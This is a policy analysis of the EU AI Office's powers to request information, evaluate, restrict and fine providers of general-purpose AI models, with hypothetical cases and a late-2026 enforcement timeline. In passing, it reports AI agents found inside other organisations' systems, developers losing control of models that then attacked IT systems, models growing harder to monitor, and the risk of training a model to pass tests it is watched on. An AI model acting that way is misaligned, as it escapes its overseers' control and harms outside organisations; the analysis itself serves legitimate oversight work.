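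A formal request matters even when a company already talks to the AI Office, because the fine for misleading information seems to cover only answers to requests. If so, a company takes a smaller legal risk by giving misleading information in a voluntary briefing than in an answer to a formal request.

### Evaluations and access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model. The office can check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, such an alert needs at least a simple majority vote. Either way, the office must consult the AI Board first but doesn't need its consent.

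The access the Commission can then request under the procedural regulation can include source code, the model's weights (its parameters), the servers it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers use it. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do, which is sensible, since a developer that could watch the tests could train its model to pass them.

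CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked in April for changes to the draft regulation that would protect the integrity and security of models. The concern is fair, because if officials or their experts hold a copy of a model's weights, thieves have one more place to steal them from.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It judges their independence by looking at shared ownership and staff, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but must give reasons. Lawfare describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's staff, and the 12-month check may shrink it further, because developers hire many of the same people.

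### Orders to comply, reduce risk or remove a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
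- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

These are requests only in name, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

The list surprisingly omits compliance with Article 52, on notification, and Article 55, on managing systemic risk. The Commission can therefore order a company to complete its technical documentation but has no express power to order it to notify a model or carry out a risk assessment. For either omission, the Commission has to fine the company or use one of the other measures.

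It's also odd that the most severe measures have the fewest stated conditions. The Commission can apparently demand a recall without first doing an evaluation, although it needs one to demand a better filter. In practice, a court would expect strong evidence that a recall was proportionate, and an evaluation is the obvious way to get it.

During a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. A company under pressure might promise to give the AI Office every future Model Report a month before launch. If the Commission accepted that as a way of reducing risk, that company would be bound by a standstill period that no general rule imposes.

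### Fines

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Lawfare puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page has only one maximum, which covers breaches of the Act, breaches of orders under Article 93, and refusals to give information or access. Lawfare, however, describes a lower maximum of 1 percent for these refusals.

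To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission has five years from the day the infringement ended to impose a fine, and this period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as sending a request. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

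Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company fails to comply. But it doesn't clearly authorise them or set a rate, so the Commission may have trouble using them against a company that is willing to pay a single fine and keep selling.

### Which powers reach an unreleased model

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported the day after enforcement began that the Commission could evaluate models before release. None of the four articles mentions release as a condition or limit, so the claim has to be checked separately for each power.

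| Power | Can the Commission use it before the model is on the market? |
|---|---|
| Information request | Probably, at least to check whether notification was due |
| Evaluation | Disputed for a new model, easier for an upgrade |
| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Mainly for the duty to appoint an EU representative |
| Order to reduce a risk | Only if it has already evaluated the model |
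| Restriction | Arguable |
| Withdrawal or recall | No, because the model must already be out |
| Fine | For duties that begin before release, such as notification |

The main objection to early use comes from the Act's definitions. A developer could argue that its unreleased model has no provider yet and isn't legally a general-purpose model.

This argument is too broad, though, because Article 52 can require a developer to notify the Commission of a model before training begins. That would make no sense if the Act covered no unreleased models. The Commission also needs the developer's compute figures to check whether it was notified on time. A request for those figures before release is therefore probably lawful, but a demand to test the unfinished model is more open to challenge.

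The objection is much weaker for upgrades. If an earlier version from the same pre-training run is already on sale, the Commission can argue that the model is on the market and that it may test the new version before users get it.

Even so, Stan's report makes the Commission's testing power sound more routine than it is. Article 92 doesn't require a developer to delay a launch while officials test the model, or to tell them the launch date. An unnamed Commission official has also said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing.

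The claim that the Commission can block market access is better founded, but mostly in the procedural regulation rather than the Act. Under Article 5(3) of that regulation, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the evidence must point at first sight to a breach (a prima facie infringement).

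This power is closer to a veto before release than any other rule for these models. But it is meant for emergencies, and a developer can challenge it on several points. The European Commission based the regulation on two articles under which it sets detailed arrangements for evaluations and for procedural safeguards in fine proceedings. A power to block a product is hard to describe as either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the regulation only lets it do so sooner. In its April response, CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence and more legal certainty in the draft.

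It's also unclear what happens to a company that ignores an interim measure. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission might avoid the problem by issuing a request under Article 93 at the same time.

A developer that has released nothing will have had few chances to commit an infringement, because most of a provider's duties fall due at release. The most likely infringement before release is a missed notification. If, as the Commission holds, the duty to manage systemic risk starts with pre-training, reckless development could also be an infringement.

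### A provider that never notifies

If the 2027 developer doesn't send the notification due on 15 February, the AI Office might still learn of the model from a news report, a rival or a member of the developer's staff. Mätzler lists new channels for this: a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

If an employee reports the model in July, the office can ask the developer for its compute estimate. If the estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer for missing the deadline. Negligence would be easy to show, since a company planning a training run at 3.6 times the threshold would probably know that the run exceeds it.

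None of this delays the launch planned for 1 September. But the missing notification gives the Commission the apparent infringement it needs for an interim measure, so a developer that stays silent is at greater risk of having its launch blocked than one that notifies. The Commission would still need evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage, and it would have little because the developer has told it nothing.

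If no one reports the model, it could be on sale for years. The failure to notify presumably continues until the developer notifies or the Commission designates the model, so the five-year limit on fines would not start before then. But a fine may not deter a company that has no offices or assets in the EU and offers its model as a free download, because the Commission would have little there to collect from.

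### A signatory that releases without a Model Report

If the developer has notified the Commission and signed the Code, but launches on 1 September 2027 without sending a Model Report or even the interim version, it has broken the Code. The Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act, which doesn't require a Model Report.

The AI Office would probably begin with a request for information. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If the office waits until 23 September, in case the developer is relying on the Code's extension, and allows three weeks for each request, the second deadline would pass in early November. If the Commission then sends preliminary findings on 1 December, the developer would have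 until at least 22 December to respond. Even on this fast timetable, the model would by then have been on sale for almost four months.

The Commission can get some of the evidence more quickly by ordering the developer to comply with Article 53. This would give it the evaluation results in the technical documentation, but not the developer's reasons for finding the risks acceptable.

If the developer wrote the missing report but is withholding it, the Commission should be able to obtain it with a request. If the developer never wrote it, it may also have skipped the assessment that Article 55 requires. Skipping that assessment breaches the Act and is subject to fines up to the full 3 percent ceiling. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but a signatory that ignored them would be unlikely to get a reduction.

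### A report that doesn't convince the AI Office

The AI Office has a harder task when the report is complete and on time but unpersuasive. For example, the Office might doubt that eight percentage points is a safe enough margin below the next risk tier for the model that completed 42 percent of the hacking tasks.

Officials can ask for more transcripts and talk to the developer. If they still have doubts, they can consult the Board and test the model themselves. If their testers got it to complete 55 percent of the tasks, that would be a fairly good basis for a serious and substantiated concern, and the Commission could request the safeguards of the higher tier. The developer might offer them first, and the Commission could then make the offer binding. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it or restrict the model.

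Meanwhile the model stays on the market, unless the Commission can justify an interim measure. If officials spend a month on questions, three weeks consulting the Board and getting access to the model, 20 business days on testing and another month discussing the results with the developer, any order comes about four months after the launch. Safeguards ordered then would come late for a model on the developer's own servers, and would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

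This developer also has a better legal position than one that filed nothing. Article 55 doesn't define acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to show more than a preference for a wider margin. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page confirms that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, although a pending case doesn't normally suspend the decision. In court, the Commission would have to explain why 55 percent is dangerous and 42 percent is not, on a scale the company designed.

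### What the Commission did from August to December

The Commission started with the mildest of these powers. The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports, and providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without risking a fine, which fits the two-step procedure Euractiv describes. Article 91 itself does not distinguish simple requests from other requests.

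Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A good Model Report should already cover much of this, so the recipients presumably had filed thin reports, had filed none, or weren't signatories. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

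Virkkunen said not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them. The Commission didn't confirm at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients.

The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI's agents were found in other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". He was describing the Commission's legal powers and announced no plan to use them. Cornelißen, who quotes the statement from the news agency AFP, considers it the first time the Commission publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

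On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, citing Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

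The news reports call this an investigation, which is accurate in the ordinary sense of the word. The Commission had not announced legal proceedings for a fine, and it can send requests without opening any.

In November the Commission contacted both companies again. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is relevant to the safeguards for future releases, but none of the published accounts mentions a question about a planned launch.

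By early December the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93, interim measure, designation or fine. ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but nothing suggests that the Commission ordered those tests.

August to December 2026 is a short period for a regulator. The Commission's first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, were against X and began within months of the rules applying to the largest platforms. Lawfare notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission use its powers.

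### The people doing the work

Figures for the AI Office's staff vary because they cover different groups. Agence Europe gives figures for the whole office and for its safety work, while Stan counts the unit that evaluates models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the scientific panel on 1 June. The panel's members are outside experts with other jobs.

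| Group | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | June 2026 | 140 |
| AI Office staff working on AI safety | June 2026 | 40 |
| Unit that evaluates models | July 2026 | 36 |
| Scientific panel (not staff) | June 2026 | 60 |
| Safety unit, as the Code's chairs wanted it | July 2025 | 100 |
| Staff supervising general-purpose models, as Pour Demain recommends | By 2030 | 160 |

The 36 and the 40 are probably mostly the same people. If the unit assigned three people to each of the Code's four compulsory risks, testing one model would occupy a third of the unit for a month. The unit could do this for a few models a year, but not for every model reported to it. The same people also have to read the reports and follow up incidents.

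ENISA and a cybersecurity unit elsewhere in the Commission can help with some of the work. Outside experts can help too, although officials still have to choose them, arrange their access and turn their findings into decisions that hold up in court.

### Full enforcement or cooperation

In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026, as models became able to mount dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them.

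The signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. They also call for support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

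The demand for verification is the stronger of the two domestic demands. Providers judge themselves at nearly every step, so an office that can't check their claims has to accept them. The law already allows the necessary checks, because testers with access to a model's weights can repeat the provider's evaluations. The main shortage is staff. Compute is harder to verify after the fact, since access to a finished model doesn't show how much compute the provider spent generating synthetic data that it then discarded.

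Automatic escalation is harder to defend. The Commission would have learned little about the incidents by fining a company for a poor answer to the first request, and an evaluation helps only if officials know what they want to test. But the letter is right that requests alone will lose their effect if companies expect no further action.

One argument for cooperation is that the AI Office's formal powers are weakest before a release, when warnings would be most useful, so what it learns then depends heavily on what developers choose to share. A company that expects every draft result to end up in a case file will share less. Lawfare also considers dialogue useful after release, provided it ends in binding commitments rather than vague assurances.

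The autumn's events count somewhat against this. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies in closest contact with the Commission, but the documents they volunteered after the incidents didn't satisfy it. Cooperation may have worked well on unreported matters, but here the AI Office needed formal requests.

Concerns about competitiveness, however, weigh against restricting a model. If the Commission restricted a leading American model, European companies that had built products on it would suffer immediately, while their competitors elsewhere carried on. Cornelißen already advises project managers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk, citing US restrictions in June on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to show how fast access can disappear. Companies know that this harm makes a recall a difficult threat for the Commission to carry out.

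The open letter argues that its proposals would benefit European companies. This is most plausible for firms that build on other companies' models, because they cannot check the developers' safety claims themselves. European developers that train their own systemic-risk models would face the same tests as OpenAI but have fewer staff to answer the questions.

### The call to pace frontier models

In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier AI models because of their disruptive potential. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries.

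Requiring prior approval would be one way to slow releases, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed this by early December and turned to diplomacy instead. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels, which had failed to win over President Trump, renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections weakened him. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

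A good reason to prefer an international agreement is that an EU approval rule would control when Europeans could buy a model, but not when a developer in California could train it, test it or use it internally. This matters because the July incident began in a test. But an agreement needs the consent of governments that may not want one, whereas the EU can change its own law.

Replacing the notification requirement with an approval requirement would still take time, because the Commission would need Parliament and the Council to agree. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, and it mostly gave companies more time to comply. Even if the Commission had proposed an approval rule the day after the speech and lawmakers had moved as quickly, the rule would not have applied before May 2027.
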